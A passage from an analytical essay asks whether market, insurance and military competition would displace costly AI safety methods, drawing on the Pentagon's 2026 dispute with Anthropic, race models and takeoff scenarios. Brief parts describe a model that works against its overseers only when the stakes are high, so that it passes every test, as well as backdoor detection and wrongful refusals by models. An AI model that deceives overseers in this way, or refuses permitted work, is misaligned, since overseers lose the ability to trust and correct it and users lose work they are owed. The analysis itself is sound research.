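An exclusion might make businesses more careful and lead them to choose a safer supplier, because they have to pay for their own losses, but only if they know about it. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says that many businesses have lost cover without noticing. An exclusion for all losses arising from generative AI also applies equally to safe and unsafe systems, so it gives nobody a reason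 to pay for a safety method. In Lo and Zhao's model, this would be a penalty with no targeting.

Some insurers do sell cover for AI, and they check the systems first. Munich Re, a German insurer, has covered customers against AI models that perform worse than promised since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began to offer similar policies through Lloyd's of London after testing the customer's model. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded around the same time, audits AI agents against its own standard before insuring them. Insurers can use such tests to reward developers for preventing wrong answers and leaks of private data, which lead to ordinary claims, but they can't use them to set a reliable price on a failure that no insurer has seen. Kenneally says standard computer-security controls didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents, so insurers can't simply reuse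 their checklists for hacking. Her company would benefit if insurers believed this, but it is plausible, since many AI failures don't involve an intruder.

Even with better tests, premiums could track safety for ordinary accidents and still leave out most of the cost of a catastrophe, because every policy has a limit. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $100 million, and there is a 1 percent chance each year of a $50 trillion disaster. The insurer's expected cost is $1 million a year, the same as if the disaster caused only $100 million in damage. A safety method that halved the risk would justify a discount of only $500,000 a year.

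Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Losses far short of a catastrophe can also exceed a company's cover. Insurance didn't fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

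### Aircraft and reactors

Aviation shows how severely a market can punish danger under the right conditions. In 2011, Boeing was losing orders to a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to update its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. To make the 737 MAX cheaper for airlines, Boeing tried to avoid the need for pilots to train in a simulator. It promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. Boeing also left out of the pilots' manual a new program that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. The program contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

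Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, in the United States for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Airbus delivered 863 aircraft in 2019 and Boeing 380, although the two had been almost level the year before. The victims were airlines and their passengers, investigators identified the flight-control program involved within months, and Airbus sold a close substitute. Even so, the prospect of such a penalty hadn't stopped Boeing from cutting pilot training, because it was already under pressure from Airbus and accidents were only a possibility. When people can recover from a disaster, the penalty at least comes in time to change the next aircraft.

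Nuclear power is closer to the case of a company that can't pay. Japanese law made the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi power station liable for nuclear damage without limit, but in practice the company could pay only what it owned. It survived the 2011 accident only because the government lent it money and took control of it. In 2016 the government estimated the total cost at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion.

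In the United States, a 1957 law caps what the nuclear industry has to pay for an accident, which subsidizes risk-taking. But since the 1970s the law has also required every operator to contribute when another operator's reactor causes damage beyond the ordinary insurance. The contribution can now reach roughly $160 million per reactor, and the whole pool is about $16 billion, so each operator can lose money if another is careless. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which destroyed a reactor but released little radiation, the operators set up an institute that inspects and grades their plants. The industry's mutual insurer considers those grades when it sets premiums, so in this case premiums do reflect safety.

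A similar pool could give careful AI developers a financial reason to inspect careless ones. It would be harder to set up, because AI developers compete for customers and a foreign company can undercut them by publishing a model for anyone to download. Most American electricity companies in 1979 were local monopolies that could pass the cost of safety on to their customers.

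## Do armed forces and states prefer the most capable AI or the most controllable?

Governments both regulate AI and buy it for their armed forces, and a state that falls behind may lose a war. According to the selection-pressure argument, if a safety method makes a weapon slower or weaker, some rival state will leave the method out, and the careful state will then copy its rival or lose to it. This will happen only if weak states suffer severely from rivalry and the weapon is better without the safety method.

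### How rivalry selects among states

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known account of this process in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), borrowing from the economics of competing firms. No authority protects states from each other, so each has to look after itself. States that do this badly suffer, and some disappear. The others copy the states that succeed. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, for example, armies across Europe copied its general staff.

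Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, applied similar reasoning to technology in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). People can usually choose between several ways of designing and using a technology, but a society whose choices leave it weaker loses ground to military and economic rivals. Over long periods, the technologies that survive may therefore look as if nobody chose them. Japan made little use of firearms during two centuries of peace but rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. By this reasoning, a state could keep a safety method that put it at a disadvantage for decades while no stronger rival threatened it, and then drop the method within a few years.

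However, a state's mistakes now rarely destroy it. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal notes that about half of the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. Most were eliminated by force, but since 1945 conquerors have almost never eliminated a state permanently. North Vietnam's absorption of South Vietnam in 1975 is an exception. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Fazal attributes the change largely to a norm against conquest. She also found that states lying between two rivals, as Poland did, were especially likely to be eliminated. Even when conquest was common, a state's survival depended heavily on its location, so survival was a poor test of which states had the best weapons.

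Selection among states now works mainly through imitation and fear. A government may copy a rival's weapons even if it doesn't expect to be conquered, because it could still lose territory and influence in a war, and its leaders could lose their jobs. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that military innovations spread slowly when they are expensive or require armed forces to reorganise. Only a few navies have learned to operate large aircraft carriers, for instance. An army can copy a model's parameters in an afternoon, but it may need years to train officers to work with the model.

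### Why commanders want control

A weapon that ignores orders or hits its own side is a bad weapon, however capable it is otherwise. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gives an example in *Army of None* (2018). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. One battery's system had classified the British aircraft as an incoming missile, and its crew accepted the classification.

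In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre suggests judging a weapon partly by how much damage it could do before a person could stop it. A gunner who misidentifies a target makes one mistake, but every copy of a faulty program can make the same mistake. If a faulty system fires every ten seconds and its operator takes two minutes to notice, it fires about 12 times, and a hundred systems with the same fault fire about 1,200 times.

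Scharre also worries that opposing systems could escalate a conflict before anyone could intervene. He compares this with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices fell about 9 percent, mostly within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when this happens, but nobody can halt a war on behalf of both sides. Horowitz discusses the same danger in *When Speed Kills* (2019), and the reasons armed forces have to avoid weapons whose behaviour they can't predict.

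American policy reflects these concerns. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon must work as expected in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If it can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials have to approve most such weapons before development and again before use.

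The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and it exempts some supervised defensive systems from the senior reviews. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. The department therefore accepts a delay to get a more reliable weapon, but it can skip the delay under pressure from a rival.

Armed forces have sometimes accepted controls that made their weapons slower to use. In the 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks to nuclear weapons in Europe so that nobody could use them without authorisation. Some commanders objected that the locks might cause delay or fail in a war. The government installed them anyway, and American officials described the idea in public, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt it too. Military rivalry therefore does not remove every safeguard that might hinder the use of a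 weapon. But the locks protected the government's own authority over its weapons, which gave it a strong reason to accept the risk of delay or failure.

### Why they might give some of it up

Speed is the best military reason for reducing human control. A missile that appears 27 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 90 seconds. If ten arrive together and an operator needs ten seconds to approve a response to each, the last approval comes too late. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can choose and attack targets by themselves under human supervision. A drone that needs a radio link to its pilot becomes useless when the enemy jams the link, so an army also has a reason to let it finish the attack alone.

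Fear of attack can lead a weaker state to automate more than a stronger one. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that a state is more likely to automate its nuclear forces if it doubts that they would survive a first strike. A state whose submarines would survive can wait for confirmation of an attack. The Soviet Union, which feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack, built a partly automatic system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible without them. Its designers still left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

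Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this fear of coming second. Two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people do. Deploying it costs *I*. With probability π the AGI is aligned and produces value *V*, of which the state that comes second receives a share *S*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state *D*, whichever of them caused it. The expected payoffs are:

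First to deploy: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. A state prefers to lead whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose π is 80 percent, *D* is 1,000, *I* is 10 and the winner takes everything. A state would rather lead than follow if *V* is above 12.5, but it expects to gain from deploying only if *V* is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If *V* is 100, for example, the leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so each state would rather be the one that deploys. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the expected losses would be 330 and 400, and leading would still be better by 70.

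Both states would gain from more safety work. In the model, the chance of success, π, equals 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety and λ is how quickly that work raises π. If λ is 0.8 a year, two years of work give the 80 percent chance used in the example. A third year would raise π to 91 percent and cut the leader's expected loss from 130 to about 10, but neither state will spend that year on safety if it expects the other to deploy first. A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, the advantage of leading grows from 70 to 170.

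But the catastrophe cancels out only if each state is sure that its rival will deploy. If both hold back, each gets 0. State A's payoffs at a value of 100 are then:

| | B would hold back | B would deploy |
|---|---|---|
| A deploys first | −130 | −130 |
| A holds back | 0 | −200 |

This is an assurance game like the one between companies A and B. Deploying is state A's best choice only if it thinks state B is more than 65 percent likely to deploy. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the threshold would rise to 82.5 percent, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe does deter a state that is unsure about its rival.

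Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which restraint by both sides is stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of moving first. He replies that the model describes the time before a race starts, whereas the AGI race is under way and each state should take its rival's acceleration for granted. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a rival building AGI quickly hasn't necessarily decided to deploy it before it is safe, and intelligence or inspections could change a state's estimate of what the rival will do. Tan agrees that reliable monitoring would calm the race while neither side was close to finishing, but he thinks it could make things worse near the end, because a state that saw its rival about to win might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

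Tan also assumes that the winner takes almost everything, since AGI would end the loser's sovereignty. Fazal's evidence, nuclear weapons and the short lag between American and Chinese models are all reasons to doubt this. But leaving the follower a small share wouldn't change the result much. If the follower kept a fifth of the value, the threshold for wanting to lead would rise only from 12.5 to about 21. The follower would have to keep about 49 percent for the suicide region in this example to disappear, so Tan favours treaties under which the winner shares its gains.

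### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had to decide whether to keep a capable model whose developer restricted its use. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

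Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without its restrictions. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Judge Rita Lin later observed that the threatened designation implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the threat to use the Act implied Claude was essential to it.

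Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the same time, so a rival was ready to take Anthropic's place, as the selection-pressure argument would predict. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff.

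The courts have split. On 27 August Lin set aside the designation under the older law, which concerns sabotage by adversaries. She held that openly insisting on contract terms isn't sabotage, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

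On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law behind this designation defines risk more broadly, and that the majority thought Anthropic's motives didn't matter under that definition. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, and warned that any replacement supplier would also have to accept the department's terms or risk the same label.

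On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending in late November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it. Until a court decides otherwise, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. Anthropic could lose this business even if it won every appeal, because both sides agree that the department may choose another supplier, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* from March.

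The department argues that an army can't depend on a tool whose maker decides what it may do. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that such a supplier creates uncertainty in operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The department rejected a model that Hegseth admired because it wanted control over how the model was used.

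It may not have given up much capability, since OpenAI's models were close to Anthropic's. Parts of the government also kept dealing with Anthropic. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, his negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency began to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, even though it is part of the Defense Department. Officials evidently wanted both unrestricted use and the best model, and tried to get each where they could.

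The two restrictions existed only in the contract and weren't alignment methods. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude, and dropping them would have required no change to the model. But the department also feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's behaviour during a war. Lin found that the company can't access or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The appeals court's majority replied that the department needs new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. Defense News reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

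That worry does concern alignment methods, because developers train models to refuse some requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to arrange a version suited to the agency's work. A commander in battle may not be able to wait for a fix as a public-health agency can. Wrongful refusals could therefore be a much larger alignment tax for armed forces than a few lost points on a benchmark.

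Anthropic is still in the market despite the punishment. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but its revenue has still grown very fast. Henderson's warning may matter more for selection, because other developers have now seen what can happen to a supplier that insists on limits.

### What the United States and China have agreed

China's leaders have publicly asked for controllable AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for safeguards at the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs. After the summit, the US government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

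A demand for controllable AI can leave armed forces a lot of freedom. At United Nations talks in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its very narrow definition covered only weapons that could not be stopped once started and that met several other conditions. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted them little.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He ranked this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay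 in Control of Military AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

These two statements differ. A ban on autonomy in major actions would still let a drone choose its own target in a minor one, and a person can be involved in a decision without having time to change it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. China said more generally in its own account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and Trump said only that they needed some joint guardrails.

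The United States and China had been more precise about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the White House announced that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use them. Either state could secretly break such a promise, but both have a reason to keep it, since neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. As Bessent describes it, the Shenzhen understanding could reassure each side a little about the other's intentions, but it gives neither a way to check them and doesn't commit anyone to using a particular alignment method.

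Bessent's description overlaps with one of the limits that Anthropic had tried to keep. The administration seems to object less to limits on military AI than to having someone else set them. It can lift a limit it sets itself without anyone's consent, but removing one from the contract would have required Anthropic's agreement too.

### Obedient to whom?

Armed forces will probably pay for many alignment methods, because they want weapons that follow orders and stop when told. They also have reason to pay for tools that find hidden behaviour in a model. In its risk memorandum on Anthropic, the Pentagon warned of a "black box" with hidden biases or backdoors. A tool that revealed a supplier's backdoor might also reveal a model that was deceiving everyone, including its developer.

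A weapon that obeys its commander can still endanger other people. In August 1991 elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, which helped defeat a coup. Machines that always obeyed would have attacked. Anthropic's limit on surveillance raises the same problem, since the harm would come from a system that did exactly what officials asked. A government would gain little from a method that lets its weapons refuse its orders, and has good reason to avoid suppliers who offer one.

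If two states order their drones to fire within a second of detecting an attack, a false alarm could start a war that neither wanted, even though every drone followed its orders. Taking ten seconds to check each alarm would make both populations safer, but a state that did this alone would give its rival a ten-second advantage. Military competition works against this kind of safety method unless the two states can agree on it and verify that both are using it.

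Even commanders who care only about control may not get it. Armed forces choose weapons mostly by testing them in peacetime, and an enemy will do things that the tests didn't include. The Patriot missile system had passed years of testing before it shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq. A model that worked against its overseers only when the stakes were high could pass every exercise, and a state that skipped an expensive method for detecting such a model would see no difference until a war.

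## Would selection act quickly enough to matter?

The argument's fifth premise is that selection has enough time to displace careful developers. Even if careless developers grow faster, careful ones might still control most AI when the systems that matter most arrive. How long displacement takes depends on *d*, the gap between the two groups' growth rates. Each year, the natural logarithm of the ratio of careful to careless developers' market share falls by *d*. If careful developers' share falls from 90 percent to 10 percent, the ratio falls from 9 to one ninth and its logarithm from 2.20 to −2.20. That takes 4.39/*d* years.

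In the earlier example, a safety cost of 5 percent of revenue produced a gap of about 0.043. At that rate the fall would take about 103 years, and with a gap ten times as large it would take about ten. For the fall to take only five years, *d* would have to be about 0.88, meaning the ratio of the rivals' revenue to the careful developers' revenue would have to grow by a factor of 2.4 every year. Safety training that lowers a model's benchmark score by a few points is unlikely to slow a company's growth that much, though a rule that makes a fast agent wait for a person might.

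Imitation can work faster than differences in growth. If both groups grew equally fast but companies with 20 percent of the careful group's remaining business dropped the method each year, the group's share would again take about ten years to fall from 90 to 10 percent. A single company can change its mind in weeks, as Anthropic did with its data retention rule after OpenAI offered customers better terms. So even when differences in growth would take years to displace a method, its users may abandon it sooner.

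### Counting in doublings

These figures assume that growth continues at its ordinary speed. Many researchers expect a takeoff, a period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and this could speed up everyone's growth. If all developers could earn and reinvest in a month what now takes them a year, the gap *d* would be twelve times as large, and the 103 years would shrink to less than nine. But the careless developers would still have to double their revenue 27 times, so it makes more sense to measure selection in doublings than in years.

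If the careful group's growth rate is lower than its rivals' by a fraction *x*, the rivals must double about 6.34/*x* times before the careful group's share falls from 90 percent to 10 percent. In the example, safety uses up a quarter of the profit that a developer would otherwise reinvest, which lowers its growth rate by 23 percent.

| Reduction in the careful group's growth rate | Rivals' doublings until the careful share is 10% | Careful share after ten doublings |
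|---|---|---|
| 5% | 127 | 86% |
| 10% | 63 | 82% |
| 23% (the earlier example) | 27 | 64% |
| 50% | 13 | 22% |

The industry can double only about ten times before it is as large as today's world economy. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate, and the world economy produces a little over a thousand times as much. Even if the industry grew to that size, the careful developers in the example would still have more than half of it. Selection could continue after that, because developers can take customers from each other in a market that has stopped growing. But a small growth gap can greatly reduce the careful developers' share only if the economy itself becomes vastly larger or the competition lasts a very long time.

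Some safety methods would slow a developer more as a takeoff proceeds, even when time is counted in doublings. A 14-day wait before using a new model in research, like the one Anthropic is trying, adds about 12 percent to a four-month development cycle and 47 percent to a one-month cycle. If no progress happened during the wait, the developer's growth rate would be about 10 percent lower in the first case and 32 percent lower in the second. With the one-month cycle, the rivals would need only 20 doublings instead of 61. A method whose delay shrinks along with the cycle, such as an automatic check, avoids this problem.

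### How strongly do markets select?

Firms in ordinary industries survive with much larger handicaps than 5 percent. The economist Chad Syverson compared plants within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries. On average, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile with the same measured inputs. According to NBER Reporter's *Research Summary* (2012), an industry in these data can be as narrow as saw blade manufacturing, and researchers have found even larger differences in other sectors and countries. The differences also tend to persist, so well-run and badly run firms can coexist in the same industry.

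Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth*, looked more directly at selection in French, German, British and American manufacturing. They separated productivity growth into improvements within firms and the movement of market share from less productive to more productive firms, and found that improvements within firms contributed more. In all four countries, they also found only a weak relationship between a firm's productivity and its growth, although selection was somewhat harsher on small and medium-sized firms. Estimates of how much the movement of market share contributes depend on the method, and some for the United States are larger.

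Both results suggest that a careful AI developer could survive for a long time with a moderate alignment tax. They give less reason to expect that it would keep its alignment method, because an industry that changes mainly through changes within existing firms can lose a safety practice without losing any firms. AI developers may also face stronger selection than factories do. A factory can rely on nearby customers who would have to pay for transport if they bought from a better factory farther away, while AI customers can easily switch suppliers, as Leike noted.

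The lead in AI changes hands quickly, but a company that loses it can stay in business. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Yet OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all building advanced models in 2023, and all three were still among the leaders in late 2026.

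The companies' growth rates also differ for many reasons besides safety. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. That is a growth gap of about 0.29, nearly seven times the gap in the example, and the company better known for caution is the one growing faster. If the two companies had started level and the gap lasted, OpenAI's share of their combined spending would fall to a tenth in less than eight years. The gap probably won't last, since a strong model or a large investment could easily reverse it.

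Differences like this can hide the effect of a safety method for decades. Suppose luck moves one developer's growth relative to another's by 0.29 in a typical year, in either direction and independently of the year before. Good and bad years partly cancel out, so after *t* years luck has typically moved the logarithm of their ratio by 0.29 × √*t*. The steady gap has moved it by 0.043 × *t*, which is the smaller amount until about year 46. Luck would matter less with many developers on each side, but there are only a handful at the frontier.

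In an appendix on the speed of selection, Lo and Zhao prove a similar relationship for their lineages of AI systems. The effect of an advantage grows in proportion to the number of cycles of training and deployment, while random fluctuations grow with the square root of that number. They also calculate that a rare type takes at least ln(1/*z*)/*a* cycles on average to overtake a common one, where *z* is the initial ratio of the rare type to the common one and *a* is the rare type's average advantage per cycle. A type that starts out a hundredth as common and grows 1.7 percent faster per cycle needs at least 276 cycles on average. Since Lo and Zhao's cycles last between three months and a year, that minimum is between 69 and 276 years.

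Their simulations are slower still. They start with an AI population that people have made mostly aligned through penalties and rewards, and then remove both. Selection then moves the aligned share towards 20 to 48 percent, depending on the case. The population typically takes 600 to 2,200 cycles to come close to these levels. During the first 50 cycles, which Lo and Zhao count as one human generation, the average aligned share is still at least 87 percent. Selection is slow here partly because the favoured types start out rare or have only a small advantage. When a fully self-directed type is already common and alignment costs 5 percent a cycle, the aligned share falls from 90 to 10 percent in only about 86 cycles. So a population can look well aligned for decades while selection moves it towards a level too low to protect people.

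### If the first system settles the matter

How much time selection has to act depends on how takeoff goes. In an AI Impacts article, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes date competitiveness from performance competitiveness and cost competitiveness, which is whether a system is about as cheap to build and run as its rivals. He illustrates all three with scenarios in which different kinds of competitiveness determine who controls the future, but he doesn't suggest that these scenarios are the most likely.

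In his fastest scenario, a single project's AI reaches a point where it improves very rapidly and becomes much cheaper, and whoever benefits gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. A rival system that was twice as capable and half the price would lose if it took 100 days longer to build. Customers' choices would hardly matter in such a short time, since in three months the gap in the example would lower the careful developers' share only from 90 percent to 89.9 percent.

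The danger comes from the race to be first. Suppose a careful and a careless developer are each equally likely to finish on any day of the coming year, and a safety method then delays the careful one by 30 days. The careful developer's chance of finishing first falls from 50 percent to 42 percent. If the window is 60 days instead of a year, the chance falls to 12.5 percent. The same delay does far more harm when the developers are close together and can predict when they will finish.

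A method with no running cost can therefore be useless if it arrives late. In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, Kokotajlo had already described a dangerous period in which people can build powerful unsafe AI but nobody knows how to build a safe version, even though the safe version later turns out to cost about the same. An expensive method might do well in a fast takeoff if it were ready in time. He gives the example of a more general form of the amplification method that Hubinger assessed. He thought it might be fairly quick to develop but costly and somewhat less capable. It would only have to be good enough to start the rapid improvement, and a project that close to success could probably find investors or a government to pay for it. (He called these ratings "hot takes", and they date from 2020.)

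In a fast takeoff, the strong form of the selection-pressure argument would wrongly rule out that method because of its lasting cost and wrongly allow the free method that arrives too late.

### If takeoff lasts for years

In a slower scenario, the world economy speeds up over several decades and comes to depend on billions of AI agents, but nobody holds most of the power. Kokotajlo expects the most popular and successful AI designs to shape the future then, so cost and performance matter a great deal, while a delay of a few months hardly matters. He suggests that training advanced AI to have human values would suit this scenario because it might take a long time to get right but add little to the cost afterwards.

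Takeoff could also last only a few years. If careless developers doubled in size every six months, they would double ten times in five years. As in the table above, careful developers would then keep 86 percent of the market if the method lowered their growth rate by 5 percent, but only 22 percent if it halved their growth rate. Somewhere between these two reductions, careful developers lose their majority, so the outcome depends on the size of the tax, which the strong form of the argument doesn't account for.

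In his third scenario, a few powerful factions spend almost a decade competing for control through propaganda, alliances and "cold" warfare. The faction with the cleverest strategy wins, even if it starts with less money. Its leaders want the most capable AI advisers they can get and care much less about the price. They might accept a safety method that doubled the price of each answer but reject one that made the advice slightly worse. Kokotajlo mentions methods that train AI to avoid large impacts on the world. These might be acceptable for most jobs in an ordinary economy, but a leader in such a conflict needs an adviser whose plans have a large impact.

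### After takeoff

Small competitive disadvantages matter most if competition continues long after takeoff. Kokotajlo developed his three kinds of competitiveness while considering the fear that, in an intensely competitive AI economy, efficient self-copying systems would eventually replace everything people value for its own sake, such as art, leisure and philosophy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the result "a Disneyland without children", an economy full of technological wonders with nobody left to enjoy them. If competition can eliminate art because art uses resources, it can eliminate a safety method for the same reason.

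With a gap of only 0.001 a year, a fall from 90 to 10 percent takes about 4,400 years. That is irrelevant to anyone planning for the next decade, but short compared with how long a civilisation that spreads beyond Earth might last. As Kokotajlo points out, luck would also matter less over a long period, because many designs would appear and small differences in cost and performance would have time to outweigh it. The strong form of the argument is most convincing over such long periods, provided that rivals still save something by leaving the method out. A method needed only while people were learning to build safe AI could later disappear without harm.

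Competition might also end. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its position and to control the main features of the world. It could be a world government, a dictator, a superintelligent machine or even a set of shared moral rules that could be effectively enforced. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argued that only a singleton might be able to stop evolution from eventually eliminating the kinds of beings and activities that people value, for instance by taxing beings that would otherwise outgrow them.

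This would reduce *d* to zero for a costly safety method, or below zero if the singleton subsidised it. A binding agreement between the main powers could do the same without giving one ruler control of everything else, if they could detect and stop anyone who broke it. Either would have to arrive before selection removed the method, but careful developers would still have 79 percent of the market after twenty years at the gap in the example. A singleton also removes the competition that might limit a bad ruler's power, so many people would consider it a greater danger than the loss of a safety method.

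Kokotajlo hopes that being early matters moderately. If it matters too much, nobody has time to align the AI. If it doesn't matter at all, the competition may last so long that even small sacrifices put those who make them at a disadvantage.

### How fast is AI development speeding up?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and assesses their risks. In November 2026 it reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, after the company gave it extensive access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

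In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Roughly, this means that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before METR's report appeared, Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, gave this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. The whole group now thinks it will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

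Forecasts that move this much in three months could move back. In February, a simple model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, had put 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032. Outsiders also cannot check the main evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

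In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's recent acceleration may come from the same advance in reinforcement learning that sped up OpenAI earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then took the lead. If this interpretation is right, Anthropic's acceleration needn't lead to further acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had also attributed an earlier acceleration, visible in three of its four measures, to reasoning models.

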